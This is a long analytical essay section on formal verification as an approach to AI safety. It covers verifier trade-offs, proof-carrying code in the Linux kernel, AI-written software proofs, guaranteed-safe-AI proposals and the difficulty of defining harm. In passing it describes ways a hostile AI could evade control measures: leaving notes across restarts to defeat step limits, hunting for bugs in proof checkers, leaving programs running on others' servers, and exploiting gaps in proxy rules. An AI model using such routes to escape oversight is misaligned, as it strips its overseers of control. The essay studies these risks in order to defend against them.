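Agarwal combines results of this kind into a trilemma, in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable over an unrestricted range of inputs, although any two of the three are possible. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may take exponential time. Bound propagation without splitting is sound and fast but fails to certify some compliant systems. A verifier that certifies everything is complete and fast but not sound. Agarwal also counts benchmark scores and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, among the methods that lack soundness.

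The trilemma rests on two theorems. According to the first, a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP, and for Turing-complete systems it follows from Rice's theorem. The first theorem is already enough for the trilemma, because "no verifier has all three properties" is the same statement whichever two properties one starts from. Agarwal presents the second theorem as an independent barrier that would remain even if P = NP. Its proof has three steps:

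1. A tractable verifier has time to query a system on only finitely many inputs.
2. Two systems can agree on all of those inputs even though one is aligned and the other is not.
3. The verifier gives both the same verdict, so it is either unsound or incomplete.

The last step works only if the verifier learns nothing about a system except its answers to queries. But under Agarwal's definitions, the verifier receives the system itself, including its parameters, and the verifier's running time is measured as a function of their size. A verifier that reads the parameters may be able to tell the two systems apart without any queries.

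In Agarwal's example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for all others, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier can check alignment by reading θ and comparing it with 0.05. This verifier is sound, complete and extremely fast. It distinguishes θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without querying an input between those values, which Agarwal holds no verifier can do.

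The example is weak even if θ is hidden. A verifier that knows the requirement would query the input 0.05, where the system outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so one query settles every case except θ = 0.05. Agarwal also derives a minimum share of aligned systems that any n queries must miss, but this calculation sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries, so in effect the verifier doesn't know which requirement it is checking.

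Bound propagation undermines the reasoning more generally, because it can certify infinitely many inputs without querying any. Agarwal uses it in an experiment on a network with 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Plain interval bounds certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but were inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, the guaranteed minimum output fell to 0.0002. Agarwal thinks this confirms the second theorem, but it is more likely that plain interval bounds are too loose, which splitting is designed to fix.

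The second theorem does apply to an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model. Two models that agree on every prompt the auditor sends may differ on others. A developer with access to the weights faces only the first barrier. For ReLU networks with bounded inputs and linear requirements, that barrier would disappear if P = NP, so the two barriers are not independent in the way Agarwal claims.

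The trilemma still holds for verifiers that must handle every ReLU network. So does Agarwal's practical advice that a safety claim should specify which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and requirement it covers, and what it leaves out.

### Hard cases and typical cases

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) reaches a similar hardness result by turning a logical formula into an AI policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Verifying perfect safety is then co-NP-complete. The paper extends the result to verifiers that tolerate a small error rate, provided the tolerance is below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. With m yes-no inputs and all combinations equally likely, one failing combination gives an error rate of 2^−m. A tolerance below that allows no failures, so the extended result still applies only to verifying perfect safety.

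Yao nevertheless concludes that a realistic tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem does not apply to that tolerance when m is 30 or more, because 2^−m is then below one in a billion.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but many instances may be easy. Pérez-Acle notes that his bound does not cover average running time. Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals would search for rare situations where its safeguards fail.

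That is a good reason to require safety on every input, but Yao's reply is about the most dangerous *inputs* to one system, while the theorems are about the hardest *systems* to verify. Seeking out unusual situations does not make a system harder to verify. A system might become harder to verify if it could rewrite itself, or write programs for others to check, with the aim of defeating a verifier.

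The competition results do not show how hard typical networks are to verify, because the designers chose the tasks. Some designers left out cases that a simple method could already solve, and the time limits discouraged including cases that were too hard to finish. The results do show that difficulty depends on much more than a network's size or behaviour. One set of tasks comes from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify.

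How a classifier is trained can also affect how often verification finishes in time. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, with 1,000 seconds allowed to check each image. Two were trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. They labelled about 84% and 85% of ordinary images correctly, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 7% and 14% of its checks. For two trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it ran out of time on only about 1%, even though the proofs had to cover larger changes, but these classifiers labelled only about 57% of ordinary images correctly.

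## Accepting only programs that come with a proof

The undecidability and hardness results concern verifiers that must give the right verdict on every program. The main reply to the argument from Rice's theorem is that someone who decides which programs may run on a computer does not need such a verifier, because they can refuse any program that nobody has shown to be safe. This policy keeps soundness but gives up completeness, so some safe programs will never run. How much this matters in practice depends on whether anyone wanted those programs.

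### What an acceptance list has to contain

Pérez-Acle states the principle using three sets of programs. P contains every program that meets the requirement, O contains those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A contains those that it does admit. A satisfactory acceptance list has

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it contains everything obligatory and nothing forbidden. Programs in P but outside O are optional, so the gatekeeper may leave them out.

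A gatekeeper that must always either accept or reject can accept every program in O and none outside P exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If it may run forever on programs it doesn't accept, a semi-decidable set is enough. The undecidability results cover the extreme case in which the gatekeeper must accept every safe program. A then has to equal P, and for a requirement such as "never opens the safe", P is not even semi-decidable.

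At the other extreme, suppose O consists of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. There are infinitely many of them, but a simple algorithm can recognise them from their text, and each stops after two steps without opening the safe, so A = O is a satisfactory list. But Pérez-Acle shows that there may be no satisfactory list even when infinitely many safe programs are optional.

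### The safe program that every list leaves out

The earlier password example showed how to defeat a sound verifier that always stops. Pérez-Acle's omission theorem extends this to any list that accepts certificates, including formal proofs of unlimited length. Suppose the list's certificate checker is n bits long. One can then write a program q that does the following:

1. Obtain q's own text.
2. Try every possible certificate in turn, using the checker to see whether it certifies q.
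3. If a certificate passes, open the safe.

As in the password example, a sound list cannot certify q. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so q is a safe program that the list omits. q consists of the checker plus a fixed wrapper, so its length is n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple lists whose checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the wrapper added about 940 characters to each.

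Every sound list omits infinitely many safe programs. If a list omitted only finitely many, adding them would produce a semi-decidable list of exactly the safe programs, which cannot exist.

But q is useless, because it searches forever for something that doesn't exist, so there is no need to accept it. The theorem proves that a list is incomplete, but not that it leaves out anything valuable. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a small language, and sound methods certified 98.2% of them for safety. A cruder list, tested on small finite models, accepted only those with no forbidden action anywhere. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. We can infer little about useful programs from toy ones, but these figures suggest that the share of safe programs excluded depends heavily on the method.

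### Types and restricted languages

Many programmers already use an acceptance list called a type system, which labels each value as a number, a piece of text and so on. Before a program runs, a type checker works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts, and it rejects the program if an operation might receive the wrong type. For example, a program might simulate a machine M and, if M halts, add 1 to the word "hello". If M never halts, the addition never happens and the program is harmless. The checker rejects the program either way, so it can be fast because it doesn't have to determine whether M halts.

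A restricted language goes further by leaving out instructions. If the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, and programs cannot call themselves, every program halts. Such a language needs no halting check, but it cannot express its own interpreter. Suppose it could, and let U(p, x) be the result of running program p on input x. The language could then also express D(p) = U(p, p) + 1. Running D on its own text would give D(D) = D(D) + 1, which is impossible for a program that always returns a number. The interpreter always halts, so it is one of the harmless programs that the restriction excludes.

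### How Linux screens programs for its kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine, so a faulty addition to it can crash the computer or let an attacker take over. The Linux kernel nevertheless lets users add small programs through a system called eBPF, for example to process network traffic. Before one of these programs runs, a verifier in the kernel must establish that the program accesses memory safely and terminates on every input (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026, *Keel*).

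*SafeBPF* (2024) describes the verifier's two passes. The first rejects programs that contain unbounded loops, jump outside their own code, or exceed the length limit, which is 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and a million for privileged ones. The second simulates the program while tracking the range of values that each register, a small storage slot in the processor, might contain. One simulated path can therefore stand for many real runs.

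Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two records one after the other in 800 bytes. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the second may use the remaining 800 − u. The second record therefore ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier keeps separate ranges for the second record's starting point and its length. Both ranges run from 0 to 800, which allows a sum of up to 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. Plain bound propagation gave loose results for neural networks for the same reason.

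Programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe programs to get them accepted. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier, and found that the original program was safe every time. The most common change, in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a caching program, had to split it into seven programs.

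The verifier can reject a correct program because of how it was compiled. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example with two short functions, which the verifier rejects if the compiler's optimisations are off. The verifier may also reject a program because of an error on a branch that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) adds a quick check that recognises some of these branches. With this check, the verifier accepted five safe programs that the standard version rejects, and its verdicts on 5,563 other test configurations did not change.

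Each further improvement of this kind adds code to the verifier that has to be right. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a logical error in the verifier lets unsafe programs into the kernel, and that the verifier is already large and changes with every release.

### A weak checker and a strong prover

Proof-carrying code avoids this problem by giving the difficult work to whoever submits the program. They have to supply a proof that it is safe, and the receiver only checks the proof. Two projects that Cai and colleagues describe, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, add a limited form of this to Linux. In BCF, it works as follows when the standard analysis cannot establish that an operation is safe:

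1. The verifier writes a formula stating that the program reaches this operation and the safety check fails.
2. A solver outside the kernel searches for a proof that no values satisfy the formula.
3. A checker inside the kernel goes through the proof step by step.
4. If every step is valid, the safety check can never fail, and the verifier carries on.

For the program with two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step is the equation u + (800 − u) = 800, which the ranges could not express. According to Cai and colleagues, such proofs have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

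The kernel does not need to trust the solver, because a sound checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. Neither a faulty prover nor a malicious one can get a false statement accepted, since no valid proof of it exists. A more powerful prover can therefore find proofs for more safe programs without making the receiver any less secure. Finding a proof may take enormous computing power, since there is no limit to how many candidates the prover might have to try. A simple program can then check the proof, and if the format is suitable, the time this takes is roughly proportional to the proof's length.

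Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an especially good task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much more work it can be to write a proof than to check one. In 11 days, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Because the checker verifies the proof, nobody has to read all those lines to know that the theorem holds, but somebody should read the short statement at the end to confirm that it expresses Fermat's Last Theorem.

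This depends on the checker being correct, and a strong, hostile prover could search for bugs in the checker as well as for proofs. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of code. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, some of which could have led the kernel to accept unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and used Lean to prove that it is sound, handles memory correctly and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Keel accepted the same real-world programs as the old checker, rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast.

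Yampolskiy's regress applies here, since Keel's proof also needs a checker, but the chain of checkers can stop at a short list of things to trust. For Keel, the list includes the code that writes the formula, the models of the C language and the kernel, the compiler, and Lean itself. Engineers can justify examining these items closely because every program that comes with a proof relies on the same few.

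### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

For a long time, the main objection to this approach was the amount of work it required. The usual example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

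In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for "fuzzing" software, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks.

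EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 existing test programs, each of which passes an input to part of a library. The proofs establish that each test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition that programmers write into the code to catch mistakes). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not come close to trying them all. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

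The guarantee assumes that each program runs in a single thread, contains all the library code it needs and has a fixed amount of memory. It also assumes that the program runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor, a type with a fairly simple instruction set, with a mathematical model standing in for the real environment. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library.

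The property is also narrow. An image library that returned the wrong picture without crashing would satisfy it. The proofs don't cover functions that the tests never call, or mistakes that arise only when several threads run at once. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the corrected code, not to the uncorrected copies already in use. Some of the targets Anthropic tried remain unproved.

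Other projects address some of these limits. Leip's team proved how a small program for x86, the usual type of processor in PCs, behaves from start to finish. The proof assumes, among other things, a particular processor model and no interference from outside the program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond crashes and proves security properties, such as authentication, of the code behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Those 26,000 lines have to be trusted, because Lean cannot check whether they describe the right requirements and the real processor.

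Mistakes can also be in the software that a proven program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification.

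All these proofs concern ordinary software, not the behaviour of a model's weights. In the library project, Claude was the untrusted prover, and nothing was proved about its own weights. Researchers have so far proved properties of trained networks only when the network was small or the property narrow. An operator could still require an AI assistant to submit a proof with every program it writes, which is close to the situation that Pérez-Acle starts from. Such a rule would limit what the assistant's programs can do even if the assistant were unreliable or hostile. It would not stop the assistant from giving a person harmful advice in plain text.

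### Building an AI from proven parts

Melo and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) want to apply the same principle to AI models themselves. Developers would start with a finite set of components that provably have some property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Anything they built from the components by applying those operations finitely many times would also have the property, so they would have an infinite family of acceptable systems without having to analyse each one.

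Their simplest example is that a neural network always halts, because each of its finitely many layers halts. The argument doesn't depend on the number of layers or the values of the weights, so it applies even to a network whose training went badly wrong. Another example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output might be 1.3 or −0.2, but a final step can replace values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. The output is then always a possible probability, though not necessarily an accurate one.

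Pérez-Acle's theory shows that even if an algorithm can generate every program in a set, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether a given program belongs to it. Somebody who receives only a finished model may therefore be unable to tell whether its developers built it from approved parts. The proposal would also need the developers to supply a record of the construction that a checker could follow step by step. That record would be a certificate, so the proposal is a form of proof-carrying code.

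It is hard to find operations that preserve the property. Stacking components that halt produces a system that halts, but many safety requirements aren't preserved this way. Suppose that one component reads private files and passes their contents on, and another publishes whatever text it receives. Each may be acceptable on its own, but connecting them publishes the private files. A useful proof about the second component would have to specify which inputs it may safely receive, and the developers would have to check that condition wherever they connected it. If a component is a large trained model, they would also need an initial proof about its behaviour, which nobody currently knows how to produce for most of the properties people care about.

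#### What a step limit secures

An agent that calls a model in a loop may never stop, even if software ends each call after a fixed number of tokens. A judge that waits for the agent's finished output would then have nothing to assess.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose a global counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. No later input may take the system out of that state. They suggest keeping the number of final states small, perhaps about 32, so that human specialists can examine each one.

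Such a counter ensures that the program always produces a finished output to judge. Melo and colleagues also state that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, but this is too general. As noted earlier, Rice's result also covers programs that always halt, and verifying a single pass through a transformer is undecidable if the text and the numerical precision have no limit. The claim is correct if the input is also limited. On an ordinary computer, a fixed number of steps already limits the input, since a program can read only so much in that time. If a whole pass through a transformer counts as one step, the length of its text needs a separate limit.

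Even then, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, deciding the question may take far too long, and a system that always halts may still be misaligned. A program can open the safe on its first step and then stop on schedule. Under a limit, HaltHarm, the program at the centre of the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, would do harm only if the machine it simulates finished early, but it would then do just as much harm. Stopping a system also does not undo what it has started, such as a copy of a program that it left running on somebody else's server.

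The paper also mentions enforcing the limit by giving the model an objective that penalises it for running too long, with a penalty greater than any reward it could earn. This is much weaker than an external counter because it works only if the model pursues the objective it was given, and by the paper's own theorem, no general method can verify that. A counter works regardless of what the model pursues, provided that the model cannot tamper with it.

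### How much capability the restrictions cost

For ordinary code, the loss looks modest and seems to be shrinking. Programmers widely use the eBPF verifier even though it forbids unbounded loops, and most of the frustration in the documented cases came from safe programs that a better analysis would have accepted. The 123 libraries are stronger evidence, because their developers wrote them without preparing them for a proof. A program may lack a certificate because no proof exists in the system being used, or because nobody has found one yet. The omission theorem guarantees that some programs have no proof, but the examples it constructs are useless. Most of the trouble in practice has come from programs whose proofs nobody had found, and better provers can reduce their number.

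A step limit is more restrictive when the task is long. An agent limited to a thousand steps cannot finish a job that needs a million unless somebody keeps restarting it. Restarting weakens the guarantee if the agent can leave notes for its next run, because a thousand short runs with a shared memory can carry out one long computation. The operator would then have to apply the limit to the whole series of runs, or erase the notes and lose much of the benefit of restarting.

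There is much less evidence about how building AI models from proven parts affects their performance. Melo and colleagues offer no experiments. Some restrictions, such as keeping a probability between 0 and 1, should do almost no harm to performance because they exclude only outputs that nobody wants. Others may do a lot of harm. The image classifiers discussed earlier on which the verifier ran out of time least often were also much less accurate. But they also had to withstand larger changes to the image, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to verifiability alone.

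## Defining harm precisely enough to prove its absence

Each software proof described so far establishes an exact statement, such as "this test program never crashes on an input under 64 MB". Nobody has a comparable statement for "this system never harms anyone". Alfonseca and colleagues avoided this difficulty by defining harm as a call to one known routine, HarmHumans(), which was enough for an impossibility proof. Anyone who wants to prove a real system harmless needs an equally exact definition, but real harm can seldom be reduced to a single instruction.

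### The same command on two days

Suppose a program controls a dam gate. It reads the water level behind the dam and sends the command RAISE when the level passes 40 metres. On Monday the gate goes up and water runs down an empty riverbed. On Tuesday the program gets the same readings and sends the same command, but a family is camping on the riverbed and the water sweeps them away.

The program's text, input and output are the same on both days, so harm is not a semantic property (a property of what the program computes), and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A verifier has no yes-no question to answer until somebody supplies a description W of the valley that determines which sequences of commands hurt people. Given W, "never sends a sequence that hurts someone in W" is a semantic property, and the theorem applies if some programs have it and others lack it.

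A camera on the riverbed would make Tuesday's input different from Monday's. Alfonseca and colleagues go further and give their superintelligence the whole state of the world as input, so that harm depends only on the program and its input. A real system receives only a few readings, and many different states of the world produce the same readings.

Sometimes even full knowledge of the present would not be enough to rule out harm. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction for a therapy. The help is harmless today but could become dangerous if a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction emerges later.

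### Specifying, modelling and proving

To prove that the dam program is harmless, its developers have to do three things:

1. **Choose the specification.** Drowning is clearly harm, but they also have to decide about wet tents and stranded fish, and about what to do when keeping the gate shut would flood a town.
2. **Model the world.** They need to describe where the water goes, how fast it gets there and where people might be.
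3. **Prove that the program meets the specification in the model.**

Rice's theorem is only about the proof. A machine that could solve the halting problem would help with the proof, but it couldn't determine whether a stranded fish counts as harm or whether a family is on the riverbed. Choosing a specification and modelling the valley would be just as hard if the program were only a timer that raised the gate at noon.

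Großmann breaks the difficulty of specification down further. People have to agree on what an AI system should aim for, and then find out what humans want and what the system's actions will lead to. That aim may also change, partly because AI systems influence what people want.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending proof-carrying code from software to the physical world. Their starting point is that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something impossible. People would control the specifications, and AI systems would write programs along with proofs that the programs meet them. Hardware would run only programs that come with such a proof. They also describe "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it lets a device act.

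They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro note that some specifications are much easier to write than others. They recommend working on easy ones, such as "Nobody gains access to this computer without valid credentials", before hard ones, such as "don't drive humanity extinct". But their virus scenario already relies on a hard one, because the design software is supposed to release only designs that are provably safe for humans.

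They expect that most powerful programs that come with proofs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would find an algorithm and convert it into ordinary code. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and a formal proof showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. This is progress on proving that code meets a specification, but addition already has an exact specification and needs no model of the world.

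### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed the idea into a general framework, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. A "guaranteed safe" system combines an AI with three other components:

- A **world model** takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the right probabilities.
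- A **safety specification** assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The number might be the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- A **verifier** calculates or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that others can check.

For the dam, the result might be that the probability of a drowning in the next year is below one in a million, provided the model is right. Besides a verdict, this verifier can return a bound that tightens the longer it runs.

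In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers the argument from undecidability by writing that "we don't need to verify general software", only systems designed for verification. Supporters of proof-carrying code answer it in the same way.

The world model can still reintroduce undecidability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing world models as probabilistic programs, which may be Turing-complete. If the model includes a computer that runs whatever the AI sends it, predicting the outcome may be undecidable, as it is for agents that can run code. The verifier would then have to use a bound instead of an exact answer, or the modellers would have to simplify the model.

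Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At the lowest level there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data. The highest level has no world model either, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The interpreter without an OPEN instruction comes close to the highest level, because its proof assumes that the hardware works but nothing about who uses the interpreter or why.

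### A causal definition of harm

An appendix to the same paper formally defines harm. Each outcome has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one.

Suppose the default is an ordinary afternoon in the valley, with a utility of 0.9. Raising the gate injures a camper, an outcome with a utility of 0.3, and leaving it down would have kept everyone safe, so raising it causes harm. If a storm has filled the reservoir, however, leaving the gate down would burst the dam, with a utility of 0.1. Raising it still injures the camper, but by this definition it causes no harm because the only alternative is worse.

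That seems reasonable, but the verdict depends on which alternatives the model contains. If the operator could have sounded a siren first and cleared the riverbed, raising the gate without warning does cause harm. The verdict depends just as much on the default. If the default were 0.2, injuring the camper would not count as harm even on an ordinary afternoon, because 0.3 is above that default.

The definition is exact, but somebody has to supply the utilities, the default, the alternatives and the causal model, and most of the disagreement will be about those. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

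### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay directed at both papers. He accepts that formal verification works for software. Engineers used it on the program that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, to rule out failures caused by certain flaws in the code. But nobody proved the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even flawless code would leave the other 80%.

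His main example is DNA synthesis. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over a period of years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating the body would also require accurate starting data, and a map that Google scientists made of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

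Misinformation is hard to model and to specify. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so it's unclear whose beliefs the model should include. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, so checking that every statement is true would not be enough.

Even a correct proof applies only to the machine it describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the machine in the proof. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections.

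The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises an older and less convincing objection. He worries that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. Omohundro replies that current theories cover everything in ordinary human experience. Some commenters dispute this, but the dispute hardly matters for the dam, since a new theory of black holes would not change where the water goes. Dalrymple and colleagues identify a more serious gap. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we could not determine whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells.

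### How far uncertainty and caution help

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The dam program takes a step every minute, or 525,600 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is only about 59% for a year and about 0.5% for ten years. These are lower bounds, so the dam may be much safer. But guaranteeing 99.9% for a year would require an ε of about one in 500 million, and evidence for that figure would have to come from observation rather than proof. Guarantees for shorter periods are easier to support, which is one reason the paper suggests deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

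The paper also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, including harm that nobody planned.

A better answer is to make the model cautious. Nobody can predict where campers will be, but the model can allow for them being anywhere on the riverbed at any time. The developers could then require that the water below the dam never rises by more than 10 centimetres in ten minutes, which should give anyone time to walk away. This specification doesn't mention people, and engineers know how to model water in a channel. The specification trades completeness for soundness, so it forbids many releases that would have hurt nobody, and in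 a storm it might forbid a release needed to save the dam.

The 10-centimetre rule is also only a proxy for safety, since someone asleep in a tent might not notice the water. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies which track harm well in normal circumstances can stop doing so when a capable system optimises against them. An AI rewarded for releasing as much water as possible would tend to find the cases the rule left out.

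### Narrow rules and stronger targets

According to a comment posted with Dickson's essay, the actual proposals are narrower than the ones he attacks. The 2024 paper mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving this requires no simulation of the human body. A machine could compare each order with a fixed list of forbidden sequences, and one could prove that it never makes anything on the list. But the paper also proposes an AI that would verify whether the risk of harmful applications of any sequence stays below a set bound, and Dickson's criticism of that proposal is fair. The narrow rule is feasible because it leaves out pathogens that aren't on the list, which may be the ones people fear most from advanced AI.

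A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives an example of harm that occurs entirely in software. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests to someone else's database server and trigger an unknown bug. The program's developers can't write a specification that rules this out, because they would need to know the flaws of every server it might contact.

Omohundro says he focuses on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, which in this example would mean verifying the server. Its owner can specify that it never releases data without valid credentials, whatever requests arrive, and the proof then covers every program that might contact it, including hostile ones. The owner can define the harm as an ordinary property of the server and doesn't have to define it as a property of the attacker, which is almost impossible.

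I find no stronger answer to Dickson in the debate than this one, but it works only for targets that engineers can rebuild.

People cannot redesign the human body to resist every virus or the human mind to resist every lie. Another commenter points out that a hostile AI could build what it needs outside any protected infrastructure.

### What the UK programme had produced by late 2026

The largest test of these ideas with published plans is a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running from mid-2024 to 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Its original aim was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper" that enforced mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only this way.

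The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

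Neither reason is that modelling the world proved too hard, so the change doesn't confirm Dickson's argument. But it did move the programme to an area where modelling is much easier. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, concentrates on attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", because one can in principle specify everything that code may do in response. It excludes social engineering, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage, as with the Mars missions, comes from outside the part that a proof can cover.

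As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described the main toolkit as still under construction. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA was also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Its *Funded projects* page lists many theoretical projects on languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The programme page reported no finished system with a guarantee about its effects on the physical world.

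The cybersecurity call plans for a separate team to attack each verified system, since the specification may overlook real methods of attack. Ammann expects such scrutiny to matter more as AI takes over writing proofs, because trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped much with modelling and specification. The enormous AI-written proofs of 2026 support the prediction about proofs, and the programme's results so far give little reason to doubt that help with modelling and specification lags behind.

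### Which properties have usable definitions

The table ranks five properties by how close they are to a formal statement that a developer could use today.

| Property | Usable formal statement? | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a fixed forbidden call | Yes | Other ways to achieve the same effect |
| Never leaks a secret | Yes, if the system's visible behaviour need not depend on the secret | Channels that the definition omits, such as timing |
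| Never causes a particular physical event, such as a collision | Yes, relative to a world model | Differences between the model and reality |
| Never deceives anyone | Only for narrow substitutes | Beliefs, intentions and misleading truths |
| Never harms anyone | Only as a template | The utilities, the default and most of the world model |

A forbidden call is the easiest harm to define because the definition involves only the program and its interface. Leakage is almost as easy to define as any visible difference that depends on the secret, but forbidding all such differences is too strict for many useful systems. A login page has to reveal whether a password is correct, and an assistant that answers someone's email has to use what it has read. Developers of these systems need to specify which disclosures are acceptable and to whom, which is much harder for free-form text than for a login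 page.

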